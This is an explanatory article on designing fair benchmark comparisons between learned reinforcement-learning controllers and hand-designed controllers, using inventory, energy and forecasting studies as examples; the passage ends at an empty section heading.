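# Comparing learned and hand-designed controllers fairly in reinforcement-learning benchmarks

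## What a comparison of controllers measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulation, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the information available at a given moment to an action. Control engineers call this a controller, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for readers in both fields, uses the two words interchangeably.

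Engineers and planners design many controllers by hand, without any learning. They write down the structure as a rule of thumb, a control law or an optimisation procedure, and at most tune a few numbers in it. Researchers often test these hand-designed controllers against learned ones on the same task and report the scores in one table. A higher score may mean that the method is better, but it may equally mean that the controller used more information about the task, received more tuning, or was scored on its luckiest run. A fair comparison is designed so that readers can tell these explanations apart.

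### One shop, three kinds of controller

*Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand* (Haines and Baisa, 2026) simulates something very close to a shop that sells a single product and decides each day how many units to order. A unit sells for £2.00 and costs £0.40 to order, and each order placed costs a further £0.20. Holding a unit in stock costs £0.30 a day. When a customer finds the shelf empty, the sale is lost and the shop pays a £1.00 penalty. Demand averages 5 units a day in a quiet regime and 25 in a busy one, with a 3% chance each day of switching between them. The shop isn't told which regime it is in. In the harder versions, goods arrive 3, 6 or 10 days after the order (the lead time), so a busy spell may be over before the stock ordered for it arrives.

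The (s,S) rule is a heuristic for this problem. The shop adds up the units on hand and on order. If the total is at or below s, it orders enough to return to S, and otherwise it orders nothing. For immediate delivery, Haines and Baisa's search selected s = 15 and S = 30. A shop with 12 units would then need 18 more, which the simulation rounds to 20 because orders come only in fixed sizes between 0 and 40. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that a rule of this form is optimal when orders carry a fixed cost and the demand process stays the same over time. The second condition does not hold here because demand switches between regimes.

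In rolling-horizon optimisation, the shop forecasts demand for, say, the next ten days and calculates the sequence of orders that would earn the most in that time. It places only the first order. The next morning it counts its stock, updates the forecast and solves the problem again. The forecast can be a single expected path of demand or a set of sampled paths. A plan built on a single path makes no allowance for surprises. With sampled paths, the shop can weigh the cost of spare stock against the risk of running out. The inventory benchmark *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) runs both versions alongside heuristics and learned policies.

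The learned controller is a neural network that takes in the stock on hand, the deliveries on their way and recent demand, and outputs the size of today's order. Training, rather than a designer, sets the weights that determine the ordering rule. Haines and Baisa trained two such networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Both receive the last five days of demand as part of their input. The MLP has no memory, while the LSTM also carries an internal record from one day to the next.

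The families overlap, and a row labelled "RL" can contain a good deal of hand design. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a learned policy that orders max{μ(I, x) − tot(I), 0}, where I is the stock on hand and on order, tot(I) is its total, x stands for circumstances such as season and promotions, and μ is a neural network that outputs a target stock level. This is a classical heuristic with a learned target. Haines and Baisa first trained their networks to imitate 50,000 decisions of an (s,S) rule, and only then used reinforcement learning.

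### How training produces a policy

The state of the shop is everything that determines what can happen next, including the current demand regime. The observation is the part of the state that the controller receives, which here excludes the regime. The action is the order, and the reward is a numerical score for the day. Suppose the shop opens with 20 units, orders 15 more for later delivery and sells 18. It takes £36.00, pays £6.20 for the order and £0.60 to hold the two units left over, for a profit of £29.20. Haines and Baisa divide this profit by 50 and apply the tanh function, which squeezes the reward into the range from −1 to 1 (here about 0.53) and keeps training stable. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

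An episode is one run of the environment from a starting state to an end, in this case 5,000 days. Its return is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At Haines and Baisa's training value of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 days away counts for a little over a third of the same reward today. The performance of a policy is its expected return over all the starting states and demand sequences it might meet. Experimenters can rarely compute that expectation exactly, so they average over a finite number of test episodes.

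*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes the general training loop. A random seed fixes the initial policy. The policy acts in the environment for a number of steps while the algorithm records what happens, then the algorithm uses that record to change the policy in the direction estimated to raise the return. This repeats until the allotted steps run out. Haines and Baisa trained their networks on 5 million simulated days of shopkeeping, with an update every 10,000 days, for a total of 500 rounds.

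The training loop produces a long series of policies, and the later ones are not always better. With a lead time of ten days, the LSTM performed best at about 4.4 million steps and then drifted towards ordering too much. Researchers therefore save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. According to Echevarrieta and colleagues, researchers usually report either the last policy or the best of those they tested at intervals, and both can perform much worse than the best policy produced during training.

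Randomness enters through two kinds of seed. The training seed determines the network's initial weights and the chance events of training, while an evaluation seed determines a single test episode, such as its demand sequence and opening stock. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single trained agent to an individual rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies. Running one rat through the maze thirty times gives good information about that rat but very little about its subspecies. Haines and Baisa followed sound practice in testing every policy on the same 30 demand sequences, but they trained each network only once per lead time. Their significance tests therefore show that one particular LSTM beat one particular MLP, but not how often a newly trained pair would give the same result, which they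 list among their limitations.

### Two questions behind one table

At a lead time of ten days, the LSTM scored 329, the MLP 151 and the (s,S) rule −201. These scores could interest both a researcher who wants to know which method is better under equal conditions (the method question) and a shopkeeper who wants to know which complete system, including data feeds, hardware and upkeep, would do better in the shop (the system question).

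To answer the method question, an experimenter holds everything constant except the feature under study. Haines and Baisa's comparison of the two networks comes close to this. The networks have roughly the same number of parameters, the same training settings and the same five-day window of demand, but they differ in memory. The LSTM's advantage grows from nothing when delivery is immediate to 2.17 times the MLP's score when delivery takes ten days. One would expect this if memory were the cause, since a mistaken guess about the regime does more harm when orders take longer to arrive. The comparison with the (s,S) rule is much less controlled. The rule makes no use of past demand, so its deficit reflects both the lack of learning and the lack of information. Haines and Baisa propose the missing experiment, which would test an (s,S) rule that switches between two pairs of parameters according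 to an estimate of the current regime.

For the system question, each side should use whatever it would have in service, because equalising the inputs would defeat the purpose. The tester should measure the outcome under realistic conditions and count the expense. Xie and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, their policy managed replenishment for every product on Tmall, Alibaba's online retail platform, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. For the company's purposes, it matters little whether the results come from the neural network, the classical formula or the quality of the demand data. Because a firm cannot observe the sales it loses while a product is out of stock, Alibaba tracks the share of days that end in a stockout and the average time a unit stays in the warehouse.

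A system comparison still needs controls, but of a different kind. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) examines the two approaches in home heating and cooling (model predictive control is what control engineers call rolling-horizon optimisation). It weighs the potential precision of predictive control against the engineering effort required, and recommends that future trials run both controllers in the same building. Otherwise, a difference in insulation or in the occupants' habits could be mistaken for a difference between controllers.

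Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations of engineered systems. They regard both as useful but think confusing them is harmful. They therefore consider it reasonable to run two software packages with their default settings when choosing between the packages, though this provides little evidence about the underlying algorithms. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo (2021), in *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches*, make the corresponding point about hardware for vehicle routing. They say a firm should use the best technology it has in production, but they recommend running every solver on a single processor thread in experiments, to remove a difference that would matter in production.

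A whole system's performance does not by itself show how much each part contributed. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) replayed retail demand through planning systems made of several parts. One part, a limit on how far an order could move from the previous one, changed only 15 of 681 executed plans, so it could have contributed little to the overall result. Another, planning over several periods, did change orders and helped in several settings with long lead times, but it raised costs by 7.6% when capacity was tight. Xu and colleagues therefore credit a component only after checking that it had an opportunity to act, that it changed the executed plan, and that the change improved the result. The opposite error is to assume that the winner of a restricted comparison will also be the best choice in practice. A method that wins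 on one processor thread without a forecast may lose in a firm that owns graphics processors and already pays for forecasts.

Neither question is about why a controller did well. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) draws on J. N. Hooker's distinction between competitive testing, which shows which algorithm performed best, and scientific testing, which uses careful experiments to find out how an algorithm works. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, questions whether benchmarks alone can support strong claims and recommends adding scientific testing. A well-controlled answer to the method question helps explain a controller's performance by narrowing down the possible causes.

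### What every row must share, and what can differ unnoticed

Under either question, four things have to be the same for every controller in the table. The first is the dynamics of the environment. Xu and colleagues pass every order through the same stock calculations and reveal demand only after the order is final. If unserved customers waited for the next delivery under one controller but left for good under another, the two controllers would be solving different inventory problems. The second is the reward, since a network trained for profit and a rule tuned to avoid stockouts are optimized for different goals.

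The third item is action limits, which can affect controllers unequally even when the limits are the same. Haines and Baisa capped orders at 40 units for all three controllers and acknowledge that this constrained the (s,S) rule more than the networks. A rule that orders in batches tends to reach such a cap sooner than a policy that orders a little every day. The last item is scoring. At a lead time of six days, the LSTM had the highest reward but the lowest service level, meeting 84% of demand, so ranking the controllers by service level would have put it last.

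A reader can usually check these four in the simulator's code or the description of the task. Other inequalities leave no trace in the scores:

- Information: the networks in Haines and Baisa's shop receive five days of past demand, while the (s,S) rule acts on the stock position alone.
- Tuning: on a simulated lunar-landing task, Patterson and colleagues show a well-known learning algorithm, DQN, losing clearly to a simple rival with settings meant for another task, and improving greatly once they retuned it.
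- Compute: traditional routing solvers almost always run on a single processor thread and learned ones on graphics processors, as Accorsi and colleagues observe, so the same number of minutes buys very different amounts of calculation.
- Number of runs: a table may set the average of ten training runs for one method beside the best of ten for another.
- Choice of checkpoint: one policy may appear at the best of 25 saved copies and its rival at the last copy, after its performance had begun to fall.

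Such differences often arise without any intent to mislead, because the methods come from communities with different working habits. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than fifteen research communities that study sequential decisions, each with its own vocabulary and techniques. Reinforcement learning developed around simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without doing damage, and its researchers came to judge contributions by benchmark scores. According to Vernade and colleagues, a contribution to control theory, which developed around aircraft and industrial plants, typically needs a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, and optimal performance is secondary. Operations researchers usually look for one set of parameters that works acceptably across a wide range of problems, whereas learned routing methods generally need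 separate training for each type of problem, sometimes for weeks.

An experimenter who follows each community's normal practice can therefore make an unequal comparison without meaning to. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the reported superiority of learned controllers for quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft) to this cause. Researchers optimised the learned controllers on the exact task used in the test, but tuned the classical ones by hand until they were good enough.

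## Writing down what each controller may know

A benchmark score can hide the fact that one controller had more information than another. This is one of the easiest hidden differences to deal with, because an experimenter can settle it before running anything by writing an information contract, which states what each controller may use during training, during tuning and at each decision. The contract is clearest as a table with one row for each method.

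### One row for each method

Xu and colleagues print such a table for their replays of retail demand. For every planning policy, it lists the parts of the state that the policy uses, how far ahead its forecast extends, what it takes from the validation data (data set aside for choosing settings) and whether it has access to any demand from the test period. The last column marks most policies as deployable. It labels one diagnostic "retrospective only" because that diagnostic uses demand from the test period. The table also includes an oracle, which has access to future demand and outcomes, only as a reference.

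The table depends on their rule that demand stays hidden until the order is final. If a programmer updated the demand history before asking for the order, the controller would receive one period of future demand, and its score would not reveal the mistake. The choice of test cases can also leak future information, so Xu and colleagues picked their sample of sales series using only records from before the validation period.

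A comparison that includes learned controllers needs more columns, because training gives a method further opportunities to absorb information. For a shop like the one that Haines and Baisa simulate, the contract might look like this:

| Method | Current state | Past demand | Forecast | Model parameters | Simulator | Extras in training | Validation data | Future outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
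| (s,S) rule | Stock on hand and on order | None | None | None | For tuning | None | 100 episodes | None |
| (s,S) rule with regime estimate | Same | Last 5 days | None | Both demand rates, chance of a switch | For tuning | Regime labels | 100 episodes | None |
| LSTM | Same | Whole episode so far | None | None | For training | Regime labels | 100 episodes | None |
| Rolling-horizon optimisation | Same | Last 5 days | Next 10 days | Prices, costs, lead time | For tuning | None | 100 episodes | None |
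| Oracle | Same | Whole episode so far | Not needed | Prices, costs, lead time | None | None | None | All demand in the episode |

Cells with nothing to list contain the word "None" because a blank cell could mean that nobody considered the question. To use the table, a reader compares two rows and notes every cell where they differ. Here the LSTM receives a longer demand history than the rule with a regime estimate, but the rule has the demand rates. A difference between their scores could come from either of these differences or from the learning.

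Xu and colleagues' table shows why it can be useful to write down what each controller may know. Their simple policy orders from the current forecast, whereas their multi-period planner uses the whole forecast path. When the planner does better at long lead times, the cause could be the planning or the longer forecast, and they do not settle which.

Even "current state" needs to be defined. In the benchmark by Barati and Hu, the basic observation contains the last period's demand and unmet demand, the stock on hand, incoming shipments, and features for time and customer goodwill. When customers do not wait, unmet demand is the number of lost sales, which Alibaba cannot observe. A label such as "informed" can also be too broad. Barati and Hu apply it both to controllers that use a few features describing demand and to controllers that use the demand model itself.

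*Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (Valiyev, 2026) compares four controllers for a simulated plant that makes hydrogen from solar and grid electricity. A fixed rule and one learned controller receive only present conditions, such as sunlight, electricity price, demand and storage levels. A rolling-horizon optimiser and a second learned controller also receive forecasts. Valiyev attributes the differences in performance "solely" to control logic, but that cannot be right for the optimiser and the fixed rule, because only the optimiser has a forecast. The claim is more reasonable for the two controllers with forecasts, although the optimiser also has the plant's equations, while the learned controller has to discover their effects by trial and error.

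The same study shows that a controller can ignore information its contract allows it to use. Valiyev's fixed rule is allowed to see the electricity price but buys grid power whatever the price. Some of its deficit therefore reflects a weak design rather than a lack of information.

### What information is worth

A small example puts a number on an entry in the table. A harbour café sells pastries that cost 1, sell for 3 and are worthless the next day. It has 30 customers on days when a ferry docks and 10 on other days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. A blind policy must order without the ferry timetable, while an informed policy can read it. The timetable is available in advance, so the informed policy is not an oracle and the café could really use it. The day's profit is

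3 × min(order, demand) − order.

| Policy | Profit, demand 10 | Profit, demand 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, always orders 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blind, always orders 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Informed, orders 80% of demand | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Informed, orders exactly the demand | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The best blind policy is to always order 30. Each pastry from the 11th to the 30th costs 1 and has an even chance of selling for 3, so it adds 0.5 to the average profit.

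Now suppose a researcher trains a network with access to the timetable, and it learns to order 80% of demand. It averages 32, which is better than the best possible blind policy's 30 but 8 below the average of a one-line rule that reads the same timetable and orders one unit per customer. A report that included only the 32 and the 30 would make a poor policy look like the better method.

The value of information is the difference between the best that any policy can do with it and the best that any policy can do without it. Write V(I) for the highest expected profit among all policies that use only the information I. If J contains everything in I and something more, then

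value of the extra information = V(J) − V(I).

For the café, this is 40 − 30 = 10. The network's apparent lead of 2 is the 10 gained from having the timetable minus the 8 that the network wastes.

Information cannot have negative value if it is free. A policy that has the timetable can always ignore it and order 30. Every blind policy is therefore also available to the informed side, so the best informed policy does at least as well as the best blind one.

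But it can be zero. Suppose the timetable is correct on a fraction p of days, whichever kind of day it predicts. A café that follows it orders 30 on half the days, earning 60p on average, and orders 10 on the other half, earning 20. Its average is therefore 30p + 10. At p = 0.8 that is 34, so the timetable is worth 4. At p = 2/3 it is 30, the same as for the blind policy. Below that accuracy, the best policy is to order 30 whatever the timetable predicts, so the timetable is worth nothing.

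*A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025) shows the same principle with a learning agent. The agent crosses a grid of four squares and sees its position but not a hidden mode. It learned a nearly optimal route when the best move was the same in both modes, with an average return of 9.79, but its average return was 7.06 when the best move depended on the mode. If a contract gives one controller information that another lacks, the difference therefore matters only if that information could change an action.

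### How extra information can hurt a trained policy

The guarantee applies to the best policy under a contract, and neither training nor hand design is certain to find that policy. If the timetable is right on 60% of days, a café that relies on it earns 28, which is 2 less than it would earn by ignoring it. Training has to determine from limited experience which inputs to rely on, and it can get this wrong even when the extra inputs carry no information.

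In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) measured the effect of adding irrelevant numbers to the observations in standard simulated movement tasks, leaving the physics, actions and rewards unchanged. Some of the added numbers imitated the statistics of real sensor readings, and others drifted during the episode. On a reaching task with six real inputs, adding 50 irrelevant ones cut the average return from 925 to 12. On a running task with 17 real inputs, the return fell from 472 to 113. Performance on a walking task with 24 real inputs held up with 50 extra ones but dropped sharply with 100.

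The added inputs did not change the best achievable return, since a policy could have ignored them. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to finite training, in which a network can give weight to inputs that coincide with success by chance. Their remedy is to take random actions for a while and keep only the inputs that those actions affect, which restored the reaching score to 929. In an inventory problem, that filter would also discard a demand forecast, because the shop's orders do not affect demand.

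Irrelevant inputs can also cause trouble after training. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), an account of a robotics competition, reports that in tasks needing only one of a robot's two arms, the idle arm hardly moved in the training data. A small displacement of that arm during a test therefore gave the policy readings unlike any it had learned from. In one team's simulations, such disturbances eventually destabilised the whole robot. Removing the idle arm's readings from the input avoided the problem.

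Even useful information may not improve a controller. Valiyev's learned controller with forecasts did not consistently beat the one without them, though the evidence comes from one-week simulations of a simplified plant. A contract should therefore let each side decline information it is allowed to use. If each method's designers test it with and without an optional input and choose using the validation data, the method is less likely to lose because it was given too much information.

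### The same forecast for the same date

Forecasts are harder to equalise than stock levels because they contain errors, and one controller may get luckier errors than another. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, solve this problem in an experiment with a battery at a wind farm. The farm pays a penalty whenever it produces less than it promised, and the battery can cover some of the shortfall. Each controller sees the present price and the present mismatch between promised and actual output, together with predictions for up to three steps ahead. The prediction for date u is

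x̂ᵤ = xᵤ(1 + σεᵤ)

where xᵤ is the true price or mismatch, σ is the noise level and εᵤ is a random draw. For each of ten evaluation seeds, Pla and colleagues draw the noise once for every date and reuse it for all methods and all forecast lengths. Two controllers that consult the prediction for the same date thus see the same number, even if one is looking a single step ahead and the other three. Neither can win through a better draw.

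In their protocol, Pla and colleagues count only future dates in the length of a forecast, whereas the earlier code for this benchmark also counts the present one. A "three-step" forecast would therefore cover three future dates under their convention and two under the earlier one. They estimate the model of prices and wind on data that does not overlap with the test period but comes from after it. A strict contract would include a note that a controller in service could not have had this data.

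Controllers that receive the same forecasts may still know different things about them. Two of the four controllers in the main comparison know the noise level σ and convert each prediction into a set of probabilities. The other two treat the prediction as exact. This difference belongs in the column for model parameters. Pla and colleagues rightly use the two controllers that share the probabilities for their main algorithmic comparison.

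The contract should also state how the experimenter produced the forecast. In the battery experiment, the error for a date stays the same as that date approaches. Valiyev's forecasts are more realistic because their errors tend to be larger further ahead. The standard deviation of the error at a lead of δ hours is σ₀√(1 + 0.8δ). For hydrogen demand, which averages about 3.5 kg an hour, it grows from 0.67 kg an hour at one hour ahead to 1.63 at twelve.

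Both studies, however, build their forecasts by adding noise to the true future, which can reveal events that no forecaster could have predicted. In Valiyev's simulation, the electricity price has a 2% chance each hour of jumping to 2.5 times its normal level. In the evening, that is a rise from $0.28 to $0.70 per kilowatt-hour, much larger than the typical forecast error of about $0.07 twelve hours ahead. A controller with forecasts therefore gets hours of warning about a random event. All controllers that receive these forecasts share this advantage, but it exaggerates the benefit of forecasts in comparisons with controllers that have none. A forecast fitted only to past data would avoid this problem.

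The contract needs to list future information that is known in advance, such as the waypoints on a quadrotor's planned route, as well as forecasts.

### Information used only in training

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the algorithm uses these estimates to decide which of the actor's actions to make more likely. Only the actor is deployed, so an experimenter can give the critic information during training that the actor never receives. In the shop example, the critic could receive the current demand regime as an input, while the actor has to infer it from past sales.

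Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show why this does not count as giving the policy the answer. Let h be the history that the actor sees, i the additional information and a the action, and let Q be the expected future return. Then

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a).

The informed estimate, averaged over the possible values of i given the history, equals the ordinary one. If the estimates are exact, the critic's extra information therefore does not change the average direction of the actor's updates, though it can make individual estimates less noisy. In the café example, V(I) stays the same, but training may get closer to it.

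More information is not always better for the critic either. In an artificial task where two of five state variables determined nearly all the reward, Ebi and colleagues compared critics by the total reward their actors collected during training. A critic without extra information led to about 106,000, one with the full state to 119,000, and one that left out an irrelevant variable to 123,000. The results varied by some 16,000 to 18,000 across runs, so the order of the last two is uncertain. The experiment still suggests that a critic can work well without the full state.

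Training with extra sensors can greatly improve a controller, even if it can't use them in the test. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on ten tasks with extra sensors, then removed those sensors for the test. One robot arm had a camera during training but had to find and pick up a block by touch alone in the test. Their method reached a median score of 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy that never had the extra sensors and 1 is the score of a policy that kept them during the test. The extra sensors helped by improving the critic, the learned model of the environment, the actions tried in training and the policy's internal summary of its inputs.

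Some rival methods used the same sensors but did worse than a policy trained without those sensors. For instance, imitating a sighted teacher worked badly when the learner had to act blind, because the teacher moves straight to the block, while a blind arm has to search for it. Hu and colleagues' policy learned to search in a spiral.

How much extra information helps a controller depends on the task. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) tested this in a physical experiment, training an agent either to reduce or to increase drag, in ten runs with measurements of the flow and ten without. Without the measurements, the agent still learned to cut drag by about 31%, but more slowly and less reliably. Only runs with the measurements produced a good policy for increasing drag.

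Information available only during training should therefore be listed in a separate column from what the policy sees at each decision, and the test must run without that information. If the aim is to compare methods, the engineer building the hand-designed controller should be offered equivalent information. For example, an engineer given regime labels could use them to tune the regime-switching (s,S) rule and fit the detector it relies on. If the aim is to choose a system for a particular firm, the extra information is legitimate as long as the firm has the simulator or sensors that supply it.

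### Knowledge built into a controller's structure

A designer can also give a controller information without passing it any data. Xu and colleagues' planning policies convert a forecast into an order in two steps:

target = (L + 1)ŷ + s

order = max(target − stock position, 0)

Here L is the lead time, ŷ is the forecast demand per period, s is the safety stock, and the stock position is goods on hand plus goods on order, minus any backlog. The formula builds in the knowledge that an order must last until the next one can arrive, and that a unit on order counts as much as one on the shelf. A neural network with the same inputs would have to learn both facts from experience.

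A main reason for designing a controller by hand is that it can use human knowledge directly. A comparison that removed this ability would no longer test that approach, though one could object that keeping it gives the formula an unfair start. A sensible division is to treat numbers as information and the form of the rule as part of the method. The lead time then goes into the contract, and the network may have it as an input. The formula stays with the rule, along with its risks, since a formula that assumes a fixed lead time will produce poor decisions for the shop if deliveries become erratic.

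Learned controllers often have built-in knowledge too. Valiyev's two learned controllers output only general preferences for running the plant, and a hand-written layer turns these into feasible flows of electricity and hydrogen. The layer keeps every quantity within its limits and allocates solar, battery and grid power in sequence, so the networks never have to learn the plant's constraints. A contract that listed these controllers as having no model parameters would be misleading.

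A controller's inputs can also contain structure that helps it solve the task. *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests a pretrained model called Jev on navigation puzzles, with prompts that include candidate routes, path distances and hints about progress. When the experimenters removed these aids but kept the model's memory and the rules of the task, its success dropped sharply on the two harder puzzles, while the other two remained largely solvable. Much of the model's apparent skill at finding routes on the harder puzzles therefore came from the prepared inputs. Experimenters can run the same test on any controller with hand-made features by removing those features and measuring how much performance drops.

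### A shared signal that gives the answer away

Giving every controller the same information can still spoil a comparison if that information is nearly the answer. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the web and estimate the probability of real events, using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Traders there buy and sell contracts on each event, so the market price is the crowd's estimate of its probability. The researchers graded forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better.

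When the models could see the market price, their forecasts all moved towards it. They scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the crowd, and none reliably did better than the market. Afifi and colleagues concluded that such a test measures how well a model copies the price. For their main comparison, they removed the price from the input, blocked prediction-market sites and their known copies, and filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff date.

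Withholding the price worsened the scores of the four commercial models by between 0.055 and 0.075, and those of the open model, trained or untrained, by about 0.04. The difference between these effects is many times larger than the margin at the top of the final ranking, where the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Afifi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of who sees the price can reverse a ranking. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model.

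Whether to hide such a signal depends on the purpose of the comparison. An experimenter who wants to find out which model is better at gathering and weighing evidence has good reason to withhold the price. A trader choosing a forecasting tool will see the price anyway, and needs to know whether the tool adds anything to it. In either case, before fixing the contract, it takes little effort to test a policy that merely copies the signal. If that policy scores about as well as the best controllers, the comparison will reveal little about their skill.

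## Running informed and blind versions of each method

When an information contract shows that one controller receives a forecast and the other does not, an experimenter can remove the difference by running two versions of each method. The informed version receives conditions such as the demand rate, while the blind version has to infer them from past observations. In the previous section's café example, the network ran only with the ferry timetable and the fixed order of 30 ran only without it, so neither method had both versions.

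The results of a paired design fit in a table with one row for each method and one column for each version. Reading across a row shows how much the information is worth to that method. Reading down a column shows which method is better at equal information. A comparison of one method's informed variant with another's blind variant cuts across the table diagonally and adds two effects together. For methods A and B with scores S,

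S(A, informed) − S(B, blind) = [S(A, informed) − S(A, blind)] + [S(A, blind) − S(B, blind)].

The left bracket is A's gain from the information, and the right bracket is A's lead over B when both are blind. A large gain can make A look better than B even when that lead is negative.

### Building the second version

Most hand-designed controllers contain a formula that needs a demand rate or a forecast. In the informed version, the experimenter supplies the true value, while the blind version uses an estimate from past observations. The blind score therefore depends partly on the estimator. If a good formula is paired with a slow forecaster, knowing the true value will seem very useful, even though a better forecaster could have achieved some of the same gain.

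A learned controller needs a separate training run for each version, because a network trained without an input has no weights for it. The informed version's score minus the blind version's is then the value of the information to that network after that training. This value can be negative, unlike the value of information to the best possible policy.

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, built both versions of a rule and set a blind learned policy beside them. Their simulated shop receives goods immediately and pays no fixed charge for an order. The best policy is then to bring the stock up to a level y* in every period, where

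F(y*) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

Here F(y) is the probability that demand is at most y, c_u is the cost of being one unit short, and c_o is the cost of having one unit left over. The informed rule uses each product's true demand distribution. The blind rule fits a distribution to the last 32 periods of demand, which the learned policy also receives.

Over 100,000 simulated products, the informed rule earned an average of 4,567.58 per period, while the blind rule and the learned policy both earned 4,548.95. Without the blind rule, a reader might blame the learned policy's 0.41% shortfall from the optimum on its training. The blind rule falls short by the same amount, which suggests that the loss comes from having to estimate demand. The exact match is probably partly luck, since the two policies are built so differently. The contract should also state that the blind rule was designed using the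 fact that demand follows a gamma distribution (a family of skewed curves for positive quantities), an advantage the network lacked.

### The gym-invmgmt benchmark

Barati and Hu apply the paired design to many methods at once. Their benchmark, gym-invmgmt, simulates 30 periods of trade in a supply network. The larger of its two standard networks has nine locations, including three factories, two distributors and a shop, and the controller chooses 11 order quantities in each period. The smaller is a chain of five locations with three order quantities to choose. The simulator applies the same stock calculations, profit formula and order limits to every controller, and draws customer demand only after filling the period's orders.

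The benchmark has 22 core scenarios, which vary four things:

- Network: the nine-location network or the chain.
- Demand: steady at an average of 20 units a period, a replay of real Walmart sales, a trend with seasonal swings, or that trend with a sudden jump as well.
- Unserved customers: they wait for the next delivery or leave for good.
- Goodwill: in eight scenarios, any period with unmet demand cuts average future demand by 10%, while a period without unmet demand raises it by only 1%. One failure therefore takes about eleven good periods to undo.

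Barati and Hu used 22 of the 32 possible combinations as scenarios. They left out the eight that pair goodwill with steady or replayed demand. They also left out the two that combine replayed sales with customers who leave, because sales records omit customers the shop failed to serve. Each controller runs 220 episodes, with the same ten evaluation seeds in every scenario.

Blind variants estimate demand from its history, and informed variants receive the scenario's demand parameters. A controller's score is its profit as a percentage of an oracle's, averaged over the 22 scenarios. The oracle plans with the actual future demand.

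Two of the paired methods use rolling-horizon optimisation: stochastic programming plans for a set of sampled demand paths, while deterministic planning uses a single expected path. Four others are heuristics. The newsvendor rule orders up to a level like y* above, and the echelon rule sets a target for the combined stock at one stage of the chain and everywhere downstream. Exponential smoothing bases orders on a running forecast that gives recent demand the most weight, and the (s,S) rule works as in the shop described earlier. The last two methods involve learning. In residual RL, a network learns a correction to a heuristic's orders. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm that trains an actor and a critic and rewards the actor for varied actions during training.

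| Method | Blind (% of oracle) | Informed (% of oracle) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | 65.7 | 94.9 | +29.2 |
| Residual RL | 58.0 | 73.2 | +15.2 |
| Newsvendor | 56.2 | 70.3 | +14.1 |
| Echelon rule | 58.4 | 72.4 | +14.0 |
| (s,S) rule | 61.1 | 71.1 | +10.0 |
| Deterministic planning | 49.2 | 58.4 | +9.2 |
| Exponential smoothing | 55.8 | 56.5 | +0.7 |
| SAC | 59.7 | 39.9 | −19.9 |

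(Barati and Hu calculated the differences before rounding, so the last one is 0.1 larger than the gap between the two rounded scores.) Scores changed by only about one point for two other learned controllers, one built on a graph of the network and one on a Transformer that also takes the last few periods as input.

### A lead that changes sign

Suppose a researcher had published only two of these numbers, 73.2% for informed residual RL and 65.7% for blind stochastic programming. The learned method would appear to win by 7.5 points, but it loses by 7.7 points when both methods are blind and by 21.7 when both are informed.

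The equation at the start of this section explains the reversal. Residual RL trails by 7.7 points without the demand parameters and gains 15.2 from them, and 15.2 − 7.7 = 7.5. The gap is much wider in the informed column because stochastic programming gains almost twice as much from the same parameters.

A reader could make a similar mistake with the benchmark's own main results table. It lists the controllers trained by reinforcement learning in their informed versions, but the newsvendor rule, the (s,S) rule and exponential smoothing only in their blind versions. Residual RL leads the (s,S) rule in that table by 12 points, 73% to 61%. The lead shrinks to 2.1 points when both are informed, and the (s,S) rule leads by 3.1 points when both are blind. Barati and Hu report the informed and blind pairs in a separate table, so a reader can correct for this.

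The same figures show that which of two methods is better at equal information can depend on whether both are informed or both are blind. Residual RL ranks second of the eight paired methods when all are informed and fifth when all are blind, while SAC ranks last when all are informed and third when all are blind. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore say which column they are using. A firm with a reliable demand model would look at the informed column, and a firm with only its sales records would look at the blind one.

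### Why methods gain unequally

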